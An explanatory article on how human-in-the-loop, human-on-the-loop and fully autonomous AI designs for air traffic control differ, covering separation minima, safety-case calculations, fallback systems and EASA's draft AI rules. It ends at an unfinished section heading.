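# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs for AI in air traffic control

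## How air traffic control works and what role a person can keep in it

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic moving. Licensed controllers follow aircraft on radar displays or through tower windows, and tell pilots what heading or level to fly and when to take off or land. Computers have helped them for decades, mostly by predicting where aircraft will be in a few minutes. Newer software can also work out a safe instruction for an aircraft, which raises the question of whether a person must approve the instruction, watch it go out, or do neither.

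In air traffic control, broadly defined, the consequences of a bad instruction depend on what it covers. A bad departure time for an airliner still at the gate usually causes a delay, but a bad turn for an airliner closing on another can cause a collision. Claims about "AI in air traffic control" are therefore hard to assess without knowing which function the AI performs.

### Sectors, controllers and clearances

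Organisations called service providers run air traffic control. The main one in the UK is NATS, and in the US it is a branch of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Service providers divide their airspace into blocks called sectors and put a small team in charge of each. Under the FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of its rules for controllers, people in two positions do most of the work in an en route sector, which handles traffic between airports. The radar controller talks to the aircraft and keeps them apart, mainly by using radar. The radar associate plans the traffic from flight data, calls neighbouring sectors and arranges many of the handoffs, in which one sector passes an aircraft to the next.

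The division of duties between the two positions is loose. "Ensure separation" comes first among the duties of both, and the FAA recognises "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" between them. A controller working a sector alone has the same list of tasks as a team of three. Giving software one of the positions is therefore harder than it sounds, because neither has a firm boundary.

A clearance is an instruction or permission that a controller gives to an aircraft, such as a heading or a level. Controllers give most clearances by voice, on a radio frequency shared by the aircraft in the sector. The pilot repeats the clearance and the controller listens for mistakes. Controller-pilot data link instead shows the clearance as text on a cockpit screen. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor, praised it in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* for lowering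 the controller's workload in routine matters. Data link also removes an obstacle to automation, because a program can compose and send a text message without anyone speaking.

### How far apart is far enough

Controllers must keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum, which en route is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either distance is enough, so one airliner may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

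The minimum distance between aircraft varies with the airspace and the quality of the radar picture. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the usual horizontal minimum en route at 5 miles below 60,000 feet and 10 miles from there up. The minimum drops to 3 miles in some airspace up to 23,000 feet where surveillance is good enough, and 3 miles is also common around airports. On final approach 2.5 miles can be enough, though smaller aircraft following heavy ones need more room because of wake turbulence. Airservices Australia's *Separation standards* puts the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, except in airspace with reduced minima, where 1,000 feet also applies at cruising levels.

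Two aircraft have a loss of separation when they are closer than the minimum both horizontally and vertically. Aircraft that lose separation at 4 miles apart are still far from colliding. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and some conflicts would disappear even if nobody acted.

Good controllers leave more space between aircraft than the rules require. Trainees at NATS learn to arrange traffic so that aircraft will stay separated even if they receive no further instructions, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Software also needs a margin, because predictions of an aircraft's position become less certain the further ahead they look. For example, the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC), which controls high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, required an experimental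 system to leave more space at later predicted positions. MUAC's slides from 2023 list the required spacing as 5 nautical miles at the present moment, 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes ahead.

### Three layers, from days ahead to the last seconds

Suppose an eastbound and a westbound airliner are flying straight toward each other at 35,000 feet. Opposite-direction traffic normally cruises at different levels, but the westbound crew wanted to leave 36,000 feet because of turbulence, and an earlier controller cleared them to descend to 35,000. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, described three layers of protection against a collision in its 2003 operational concept.

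Flow management belongs to the earliest layer. It adjusts routes and departure times so that no part of the airspace receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, coordinates this work in Europe. Under its *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), the work begins seven days or more before the flight and continues through the day of the flight. EUROCONTROL calls the same-day phase "tactical flow management", which is easily confused with tactical control, the separate job of keeping aircraft apart over the next few minutes.

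When demand threatens to overload a sector, people first discuss what to do, and if they cannot agree, the local flow management staff decide whether to impose a limit. If a limit is imposed, a program draws up a list of slots. A limit of 28 flights an hour for four hours gives 112 slots, roughly two minutes apart. The program provisionally places flights in the order they would have reached the sector, and reorders them as new flight plans arrive. Two hours before an aircraft is due to leave the gate, the program sends its take-off time to the airline and the tower. It then tries every minute to find an earlier slot. By default it sends any improvement at once, but an airline can ask to receive a proposal instead and accept or refuse it. Staff at EUROCONTROL can also reallocate a slot by hand.

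So both airliners in the example may have taken off at times that no person individually approved. Flow management may have reduced the traffic around them, but it has done nothing specifically to keep these two apart.

ICAO calls tactical control "separation provision" and divides it into four steps. A person or a machine must detect the conflict, formulate a solution, communicate it so that the aircraft changes its path, and monitor the result until the danger is over. The new path must also be checked for conflicts, because resolving one conflict can create another.

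Collision avoidance comes last. If separation has broken down, cockpit equipment issues instructions to climb or descend. ICAO does not count this equipment when it calculates the safety required of separation provision, so a service provider cannot use it to justify a weak design on the ground.

### Three designs for the same decision

For tactical control, as for any other function, the division of work between software and people can take one of these forms:

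- Human-in-the-loop: no instruction takes effect until a controller has approved it.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system decides and acts by itself while a person monitors it and can override it.
- Full autonomy: the system decides and acts with no person supervising in real time.

Whether a system is human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop does not depend on whether its software is AI. EUROCONTROL's slot program follows fixed rules and is human-on-the-loop, while a neural network that only suggests headings to a controller is human-in-the-loop. Tactical control today is clearly human-in-the-loop. Its decision-support tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts, but Carvell and colleagues report that the tools do not suggest what to do.

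The obvious solution for the head-on pair is to send the westbound aircraft down another 1,000 feet, to 34,000, well before the two come within 5 miles of each other. This also passes the test NATS sets its trainees, because once the aircraft is level at 34,000 feet, the pair will stay apart even if the radio then fails. The table follows that descent through ICAO's four steps, assuming software that can propose it.

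| Step | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the conflict | Software flags the pair, unless the controller has seen it first | Software detects it; the supervising controller may notice it too | Software detects it |
| Choose the solution | Software proposes the descent; the controller accepts, changes or rejects it | Software chooses the descent; the supervisor can overrule the choice | Software chooses the descent |
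| Transmit it | The controller speaks the clearance or releases it by data link | Software sends the clearance unless the supervisor stops it | Software sends the clearance |
| Check the result | The controller watches the descent, with software alerts as a backstop | Software tracks the descent; the supervisor watches the traffic and the software | Software tracks the descent and corrects any deviation |

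The designs differ most when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the proposed descent stays on the screen and the airliners keep closing. With a human on the loop, the descent goes out. An inattentive controller is therefore dangerous in the first case even when the software is right, and in the second mainly when it is wrong. (A controller who accepts every proposal without looking has, in effect, moved from one design to the other, whatever the manual calls the arrangement.)

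A supervisor also has limited time to override a clearance. Once the westbound crew have begun to descend, the supervisor cannot take the clearance back and can only issue another. The aircraft are closing at the sum of their speeds, which leaves minutes at most. ICAO uses the term "separation provision intervention capability" for how well a person or system can detect a conflict, solve it, carry out the solution and monitor it. ICAO expects this capability to differ between an automated system and others who might intervene, and requires designers to account for it when they set separation minima. It seems to follow that a margin wide enough for software acting alone may be too narrow for a person who must first notice that the software has gone wrong.

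Even the final check that two aircraft have passed each other relies on people. Under the FAA's rules for en route traffic on opposite courses, a controller may stop applying vertical separation only after telling one pilot about the other aircraft, hearing that pilot report seeing it pass, and watching the two radar targets pass each other. Fully autonomous software would need a substitute for that exchange, or it could keep the aircraft at separate altitudes until they were 5 miles apart again, which is safe but ties up airspace for longer.

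Human factors researchers use these terms slightly differently. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) reserves "in the loop" for direct control, such as a controller issuing a constant stream of take-off and landing clearances at a busy airport. A controller who only approves a machine's proposals has less direct control of the traffic, but still counts as human-in-the-loop by the definition above. Barshi, a researcher at NASA, regards being on the loop as the tricky position. The supervisor's only job is to make sure that the automation does what its designers intended, until it fails and the supervisor has to step in.

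Responsibility is a separate matter from who sends the message. In *Collaboration with Automation*, Drogoul and Palanque (2024) classify relationships between people and machines by who holds control, authority and responsibility. They argue that a person who delegates tasks to a partly autonomous system and monitors it from "over" the loop still holds all three. They place the human outside the loop when person and system share authority and responsibility equally and the system acts by itself. A supervisor may not truly control a decision that software made seconds earlier, but the arrangement makes clear who answers for it. ICAO also requires that there be no doubt about who the "separator" is before any separation begins. The separator can be the aircraft's operator or the service provider. Since a service provider is an organisation, it could remain the separator under full autonomy,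 with no controller on duty. ICAO's concept does not specify which person in the organisation would then answer for a mistake.

### How the public debate loses the middle design

People outside the profession tend to see only two options, a human controller with a helpful tool or a machine with no controller. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported that US transportation secretary Sean Duffy promised AI would assist controllers rather than replace them, and would enter US airspace gradually and under human oversight. "Assist" suggests that controllers would still approve every instruction, but "human oversight" applies equally to software that issues instructions while a controller watches. The difference matters to an already uneasy public; Rose (2026), in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, described the FAA as overhauling its systems amid rising anxiety about AI.

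Human-on-the-loop designs can also be mistaken for full automation. Scientific American suggested that control towers might be "ripe for full automation", with human intervention "the exception, not the rule". But a person who intervenes only occasionally still has to be present, trained and watching, so this design is human-on-the-loop. A service provider that adopted it would still need controllers on every shift, and anyone who took "full automation" to mean an empty control room would badly overestimate the saving in staff.

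Official documents are not immune. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that steers research on air traffic management, ranks human roles by level in SESAR JU's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, an annex to its *European ATM Master Plan* (2025). The "director" at level 2 has the final say on each solution, so this is human-in-the-loop. At level 3 the "supervisor" decides which aircraft the automation will guide and can override it, which is human-on-the-loop. Level 4 is the awkward one. There the human is a "safeguarder" and the system operates "fully autonomously under the supervision of the human", suggesting a return to a lower level when it nears the limits of what its designers built it for. If the safeguarder watches the traffic all the while, level 4 is human-on-the-loop with a good alarm. If the safeguarder does other work until the alarm sounds, nobody is supervising in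 real time, and for that period the system has full autonomy. SESAR JU's wording allows either reading. (EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has a scale of its own for AI.)

In slides from 2023, MUAC's engineers defined full automation as a completely autonomous system under the supervision of "the system itself and a few system engineers". Those engineers would presumably look after the machinery rather than the aircraft, so this is full autonomy in the strict sense.

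### Different designs in one control centre

A control centre can use different designs for different work. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned system for Maastricht that would show controllers the conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones, which is human-in-the-loop. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, the same system would carry out its solutions autonomously. Another set of slides by MUAC traces the idea to a wish for a system that could handle traffic between one and three in the morning. According to the slides, the centre aims to fully automate planning before the tactical phase, provide decision and execution support for complex traffic, and fully automate separation for basic traffic. ARGOS was not yet in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

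The head-on pair could thus be handled under different designs depending on the traffic. At two in the morning, with no other aircraft near, the software might send the westbound airliner down to 34,000 feet by itself. At ten, with a third aircraft already at 34,000 and others climbing through, it would propose a solution to a controller. This arrangement depends on the boundary between the two kinds of traffic, and the engineers at MUAC thought this hard enough to define that they saw a need for a study of what counts as basic traffic. Somebody also has to decide when to switch from one design to the other. A single thunderstorm can make an easy night difficult, and a controller who has had nothing to do since one o'clock would then have to take over the traffic.

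### "Human-in-the-loop" as the name of an experiment

Researchers in this field also use "human-in-the-loop" for a simulation with human participants. In the most common kind, controllers handle simulated traffic in real time, often to try out a new tool or procedure. "Real-time simulation" is a clearer name for this kind. It can test any design that keeps a person involved, including one in which the software issues the clearances and the controller supervises.

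The two meanings can conflict. In the experiments that Carvell and colleagues call human-in-the-loop testing, software controls the simulated aircraft alone and no controller approves its clearances. The humans are instructors from NATS's training college, who watch three half-hour runs and grade the software on the practical skills they would look for in a trainee, such as safety and planning. A certified assessor then reads their reports and decides whether the software passes. If the head-on pair turned up in one of those runs, the instructor would leave the software to handle it and would record how well the software did.

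## The safety argument each design needs

Some of the differences between the three designs can be calculated without an experiment. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers have to account for the dangerous clearances that the software will sometimes produce. If a controller approves every clearance, they can rely on the controller to reject most of the dangerous ones. If a person only supervises, they can rely on that person to catch only the errors that leave enough time to act. Under full autonomy, the software and its backups have to be safe enough on their own.

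### When a controller approves each clearance

A dangerous clearance from the software reaches an aircraft only if the controller fails to spot it, so roughly:

dangerous clearances per hour = software errors per hour × chance that the controller misses the error

Suppose the software proposes one dangerous clearance in every 10,000 flight hours, and controllers miss 1% of them. One dangerous clearance then gets through per million flight hours. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) puts traffic at Maastricht at 5,500 flights a day. A country with that much traffic, where each flight spends an hour under control, has about 2 million flight hours a year. Its controllers would see a dangerous proposal about every two days and miss about two a year. Most of those would not end in a collision, because the pilots, the cockpit equipment or luck would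 usually keep the aircraft apart.

The multiplication is valid only if 1% is the miss rate for the errors this software makes. Suppose one error in ten comes from a wrong aircraft position, and the controller's display shows the same wrong position. The controller will miss all of those errors and 1% of the others, for a total of 10.9%. A dangerous clearance then gets through every 17 days. Extra vigilance hardly helps, because a controller who caught all the other errors would still miss 10%.

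Deference is worse. If the data are good but the controller accepts half of the proposals without checking them, the miss rate is 50.5%, and a dangerous clearance gets through every three or four days. Deferring would be understandable, because in a country with 300 controllers, each would see a dangerous proposal only about once in 18 months, and even less often with better software. Reducing the software's error rate therefore probably raises the other factor in the multiplication, the chance that a controller misses an error. Only experiments with controllers can show by how much.

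The formula also leaves out conflicts that the software misses. If the software doesn't detect the head-on pair at 35,000 feet, it proposes nothing, and the controller has to find the conflict unaided.

### The supervisor's time budget

With a human on the loop, the same multiplication applies, but the miss rate includes every error that the supervisor notices too late. Suppose the software has done nothing about the head-on pair, and the aircraft are 30 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots. The gap shrinks by a mile every four seconds, so they lose their 5-mile separation after 100 seconds.

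This example assumes that the supervisor needs 10 seconds of that time to speak an instruction and hear the pilot repeat it, and that the crew need another 10 to start the descent. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft then takes 40 seconds to descend the required 1,000 feet. This leaves the supervisor 40 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, or less if another pilot is talking on the frequency or the crew mishear.

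Data link would not help here. In *Transforming the NAS* (2004), Erzberger proposed that ground software separate en route traffic over the US and send its clearances by data link. He expected the whole exchange with an aircraft to take up to two minutes in normal circumstances. He also put the interval between radar updates at about 12 seconds, so the supervisor's display would update about three times in forty seconds.

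Each extra 15 miles of distance gives the supervisor another minute, so stepping in earlier would help, but the supervisor can't distinguish software that will act later from software that has failed. Erzberger's main program could resolve a conflict at any time from 20 minutes to one minute before the loss of separation, and a backup program would hold its own solution until one or two minutes before. A supervisor who waited to see whether the backup would act could have 60 seconds left, and the radio call, the crew's response and the descent would take all of that time. A designer could ease this problem by making the software act, or at least display its plan, by a fixed deadline several minutes before the loss of separation, so that the supervisor would know it had failed if it did neither.

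### Bainbridge's argument

Even the 40-second figure depends on the supervisor looking at the right pair of aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck, gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

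Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm has to do the watching instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If the designers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

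Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a mental picture of the current situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the supervisor of the head-on pair has 40 seconds. Early supervisors would at least have years of manual control behind them, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations could have the same skills.

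The attention result concerns displays on which little happens, so it applies better to a control room at Maastricht in the small hours than on a busy morning. However, while an operator can often shut down a plant, Bainbridge herself gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that can't be shut down and has to be stabilised. Her remedies included a spell of manual control in each shift, simulator practice, and drilled responses that buy time. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said they should not build the system. She also thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely intervene. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her argument to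 her own field, whose standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can themselves make a problem bigger.

Supervision may still be worthwhile despite Bainbridge's argument, but whoever writes the safety case has to show that it is. Without evidence that supervisors catch errors in time, a human-on-the-loop design has to meet almost the same standard as full autonomy.

### Why testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough

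If software fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−pT), which drops to 5% when pT is about 3. So after 3/p hours without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the software's true failure rate is below p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose the country with 2 million flight hours a year will accept at most one uncaught dangerous clearance per billion flight hours. This limit is illustrative and may differ from what regulators require. If nobody is there to catch errors, the software must run for 3 billion flight hours without a dangerous clearance to show that it meets the limit. That is about 1,500 years of the country's traffic, or 150 years for a country ten times as busy. The table uses the miss rates worked out above to show how much a person could shorten the test.

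| Who catches the software's errors | Share missed | Software errors allowed per billion flight hours | Error-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller who checks every proposal against independent data | 1% | 100 | 15 years |
| The same controller, when one error in ten comes from shared data | 10.9% | 9 | 160 years |
| A controller who accepts half the proposals unchecked | 50.5% | 2 | 750 years |
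| Nobody | 100% | 1 | 1,500 years |

These totals rest on favourable assumptions. The software, traffic and procedures must stay the same throughout, so strictly, testing must start again after every update. Somebody must notice every error. The totals also assume that no errors occur during the test, and a single one raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or from 1,500 years to about 2,400. Finally, the hours must be independent of one another, but a thousand quiet nights on the same routes presumably provide much less information than a thousand varied ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a method for assessors who are unsure whether one run is related to the next. A looser target reduces the totals in proportion, so fully autonomous software would need 15 years of testing if the target were one uncaught error per 10 million hours.

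Simulators can run years of traffic in an afternoon, but the results are evidence only about the situations that someone thought to simulate. The amount of testing needed to show that software is reliable enough is also a long-standing problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that every statistical method required impractical amounts of testing, even those that extrapolate from the improvement as programmers fix faults. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), using self-driving cars as its example, combines test results with evidence from design and verification, which can greatly reduce the testing needed if that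 other evidence is strong.

The other evidence is hard to get for machine learning. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a neural network mathematically, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, point out that the computation required by one pioneering method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Ordinary accuracy scores are of little use at these rates. Drogoul and Palanque describe an image-recognition system for finding runway debris that was about 94% accurate. It found 1,566 objects and missed 215, or roughly one in eight. Separating aircraft is a different function, and software for tactical control need not perform that badly, but a score that looks respectable in computer vision is still several orders of magnitude away from anything in the table.

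### The fallback problem

A service provider may want the software in order to handle more traffic. According to Erzberger, one controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector. He expected his mature system to double or triple capacity and to merge three to five sectors into one. If that system stopped, a controller could face at least 30 or 45 aircraft. The limit varies from place to place (de Rooij gives 20 to 25 flights for a large combined sector at Maastricht), but once automation raises traffic above the local limit, even an alert and well-trained supervisor is no longer a fallback.

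The same thing happens if traffic stays constant and the provider halves the staff. It can even happen with a human in the loop. If a controller can manage 15 aircraft alone but 25 with a tool that proposes solutions for approval, a tool failure at 25 leaves the controller with ten aircraft too many.

In Erzberger's design, controllers would take over individual aircraft, such as one whose data link had failed, but they would not be responsible for separating the rest. The design therefore needs something else to keep traffic safe when the main program fails.

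A runtime monitor, the lightest candidate, is a separate program that checks each clearance before transmission and blocks any that breaks a simple rule. It could stop the software from sending the westbound airliner down onto another aircraft, but it can't help if the software sends nothing. It is also hard to establish that the monitor fails independently of the software it checks. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, at least at the very low failure rates that matter here.

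A sound rule is also not enough if the data are bad. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated small delivery drones that kept apart by changing speed, using behaviour learned in millions of training interactions. They corrupted the position and speed data so that dangerous encounters looked harmless, then tested two safeguards. The first worked out the most dangerous situation consistent with the data and overrode any speed change that broke a hand-written rule in that situation, but this made almost no difference. The second gave the same worst case to the learned software as its input, which cut near-collisions by 90%. Drones with a 100-metre separation minimum are very different from airliners, and both safeguards need an assumed limit on how wrong the data can be. But the experiment suggests that a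 safeguard can work better by changing the software's input than by only vetoing its actions.

A backup program can act as well as veto. Erzberger expected his main program to exceed a million lines of code, too many to establish its reliability rigorously. He therefore added a backup of about 20,000 lines, called TSAFE, which would run on separate computers and share no code with the main program. It looks only three or four minutes ahead. For each pair of aircraft, it projects two paths per aircraft, one if it carries on as it is and one if it follows its flight plan, and checks all four combinations for conflicts. This lets it detect a conflict caused by an aircraft that fails to level off. Its solutions are mostly simple turns, climbs or descents that stay free of conflict for about four minutes while the main program looks for something better. They do not return the aircraft to its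 route, and if the main program stays down, TSAFE has to keep renewing them. Erzberger regarded the rule for switching between the programs as a crucial design issue and left it open.

Both programs also depend on data about the aircraft's positions. In *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, Thipphavong modelled the whole arrangement, including the cockpit's collision avoidance equipment and the pilots' eyesight. Near-collisions occurred in 2.9 of every 100 million trials. In 2.7 of those 2.9, the ground system could not locate at least one of the aircraft, which disabled both the main program and the backup. Cases in which both programs detected the conflict but neither resolved it were almost a million times rarer.

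The transponder, the onboard radio unit that answers radar signals, matters most because the ground system and the cockpit's equipment both rely on it. When Thipphavong's model made it 100 times more likely to fail, the average time between collisions fell from 246 years to 10. *Safety and sensitivity analysis of the advanced airspace concept for nextgen* also identifies the transponder as critical. This is the shared-data problem again, but with a second program instead of a controller. Thipphavong's model didn't include the raw echo that radar can still pick up from an aircraft with a dead transponder. A controller could use that echo, so a person with a separate source of information may be more useful than another program that relies on the same one.

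Christensen and colleagues describe a stricter kind of backup for neural networks in the cockpit. Engineers start with a reference table that gives the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, train a network to reproduce it, and store a correction wherever the network is wrong. Their better networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the stored corrections covered the rest, so the combined system matched the table at every point. However, the guarantee depends on the table being correct, and the table covers only encounters between two aircraft. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a table for a sector with 15 aircraft.

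Keeping traffic on safe paths can also allow time to respond to a failure. NATS teaches its trainees to give clearances that stay safe even if nobody says anything further. If every clearance does, a failure need not become an emergency at once. Erzberger's main program would typically keep all trajectories free of conflict for 10 minutes, and never less than five, so that traffic could "coast" through an outage. But 10 minutes is less than the 15 minutes that Bainbridge's operators wanted before taking over. Storms and emergencies also make aircraft leave their cleared paths, and traffic cannot coast for long on approach, where streams of aircraft converge on one runway.

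Limiting traffic to what controllers could handle unaided is the most dependable answer, but the least attractive commercially. It keeps controllers as a real fallback, but the provider gives up the extra capacity AI could add. The limit has to reflect what controllers can do after months of supervising. If Bainbridge is right that skills decline without use, the limit should fall over time unless controllers keep practising.

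### Levels of automation, and which flights get them

In the designs described so far, the software does the same amount of work for every flight. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can set a different level of automation for each. The main criteria are the effects on the person: workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

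Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which de Rooij reproduces, illustrates possible levels of automation for decisions. At level 5 of 10, the computer acts if the person approves, which is human-in-the-loop. At level 6, it informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which is human-on-the-loop, but the head-on pair at 30 miles does not leave plenty of time. From level 7 up, the person learns of the action afterwards or not at all.

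Dividing the task into stages helps a safety case by showing where shared errors come from. Automation already acquires and analyses much of the information in today's control rooms, so a controller who approves a proposal is checking it against a traffic picture produced by other software. Even in a design with a strict approval step, that check may be less independent than it appears.

According to de Rooij, some critics object that the model's numbered levels suggest that higher is better, when a middle level may be worse than either neighbour. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a gap between the predictions and real life. It therefore seems better to use the model to list design choices and to get the miss rates from another source.

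Most plans raise the level of automation for one function at a time, across all flights, which De Rooij calls function-based automation. For example, software might propose every resolution in the sector while the controller checks each one. The controller's work then follows the software's, and a conscientious controller has to analyse the situation again before approving, which can take as long as solving it from scratch. The alternative is to automate all functions for some flights and leave the others entirely to the controller. De Rooij calls this constraint-based automation, and it is also known as flight-based automation. The software might take the overflights that cross the sector at a steady level, while the controller keeps the flights that climb and descend through other traffic.

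Flight-based automation avoids some of the difficulties Bainbridge described, because the controller still controls traffic and stays in practice on the hard cases. The software also has a narrower task, which should make it easier to verify. But nobody approves its clearances, so the software alone is the first line of defence for the flights it handles.

The hardest cases are conflicts between a flight managed by the software and one managed by the controller. Each may wait for the other to act, or both may descend their aircraft to the same altitude. One of them must therefore be responsible for resolving such conflicts. In his experiments with controllers from Maastricht, de Rooij assigned them all to the controller, reasoning that the software could not know what the controller was planning. The controller then has to resolve a conflict involving an aircraft that he or she may hardly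 have looked at.

Flight-based automation also has the fallback problem. If the software is handling 15 flights and the controller 12 when the software stops, the controller must handle all 27. A provider that based its capacity limit only on the controller's 12 flights would have no fallback for the other 15.

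## What regulators require as automation takes over decisions

Regulators set the requirements that a service provider's safety case must meet. They have made the most progress on AI that advises controllers and the least on AI that acts alone. Neither EASA, the FAA nor the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appears to have published a procedure for approving fully autonomous tactical control.

### EASA's levels

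EASA classifies AI by how much of the decision a person keeps, and its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators describes four levels (EASA, 2026). Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. Level 1 AI supports a person who decides, level 2 AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 AI may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

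EASA's latest draft guidance divides each of the top three levels in two, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters by the anonymous blogger mefby. The table applies the sub-levels to the head-on airliners at 35,000 feet.

| EASA level | What the software does about the conflict | What the person does | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Highlights the pair | Finds a solution and issues it | Human-in-the-loop |
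| 1B | Proposes that the westbound aircraft descend | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2A | Sends the descent, in pursuit of the controller's goal | Watches and can override | Human-on-the-loop |
| 2B | Sends the descent as a teammate that shares the controller's goal and picture of the traffic | Watches, exchanges information with the software and can override | Human-on-the-loop |
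| 3A | Sends the descent | Steps in only if the software raises an alert | Full autonomy until the alert |
| 3B | Sends the descent | Nothing | Full autonomy |

Level 3A resembles the "safeguarder" in SESAR JU's scale but is less ambiguous, because the person steps in only after an alert. A provider that describes a level 3A system as "overseen by a human" is using EASA's vocabulary correctly, but a reader could easily think someone is watching the traffic.

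The levels apply only to AI, and it isn't always clear whether a conflict-resolution program qualifies. The draft excludes traditional programs in which engineers wrote and can trace every rule, according to mefby. However, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, includes "search and optimisation methods" in the agency's definition of AI. A program that searches through possible turns and descents until it finds a safe one could therefore count as either AI or conventional software. If it counts as conventional software, the provider still needs an ordinary safety case but not the extra evidence required for AI, even if nobody supervises the program.

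### The draft specifications for levels 1 and 2

EASA began turning its guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal published on 10 November 2025, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications cover levels 1 and 2 and are generic, so the same text would apply to an engine inspection tool and a conflict resolver. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported a three-month consultation, with a second proposal to follow in 2026 that would apply the framework to each branch of aviation. EASA did not list that second proposal among its recent AI work for the September 2026 conference. Air traffic control therefore has draft AI specifications, but not the amendments that would build them into its own rules.

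AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main areas of EASA's proposal for data-driven AI. AI assurance is probably the most expensive of these. Engineers can't trace each part of a trained neural network back to a written requirement, as they can with a conventional program. EASA instead uses the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the AI must handle. The applicant has to show that the training data and tests cover those conditions.

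*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants representative data, complete verification and evidence that the system's operational design domain contains no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, then checking how much data each box contains and whether the model is stable there.

A conflict resolver needs ten numbers to describe two aircraft roughly: the altitude, speed, heading and vertical rate of each, plus two horizontal distances that fix their relative position. Dividing each number into ten ranges gives 10 billion boxes, one for each combination. A third aircraft adds six more numbers and multiplies the total by a million. Many of the boxes describe impossible or harmless traffic, and good engineers would find a more economical description, but recorded traffic from a sector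 of 15 aircraft still won't fill a useful fraction of them. EASA seems to accept the difficulty, since mefby reports that the latest draft aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead of exhaustive proof.

The development process changes too. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version for AI is a W, in which one V covers the model's data, training and verification and the other covers the software that runs it. Christensen and colleagues describe a recurring mismatch between machine learning, in which engineers train, test and retrain models, and aviation standards, which require documents at fixed stages.

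Explainability means giving people enough information about how the AI reached a result. mefby distinguishes what the user needs during operations from what engineers and accident investigators need afterwards. In the head-on example, an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read would use half of the supervisor's 40 seconds. For most conflicts, a line on the radar display showing the proposed path may be enough explanation.

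EASA's human factors theme requires a workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. Its ethics theme also bears on safety. Waller's slides list the risk of de-skilling, one of Bainbridge's main worries, among the ethics objectives and move over-reliance on AI to human factors. An applicant who treated the ethics assessment as a formality could therefore miss evidence directly relevant to whether controllers can take over.

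### What the June 2026 draft adds

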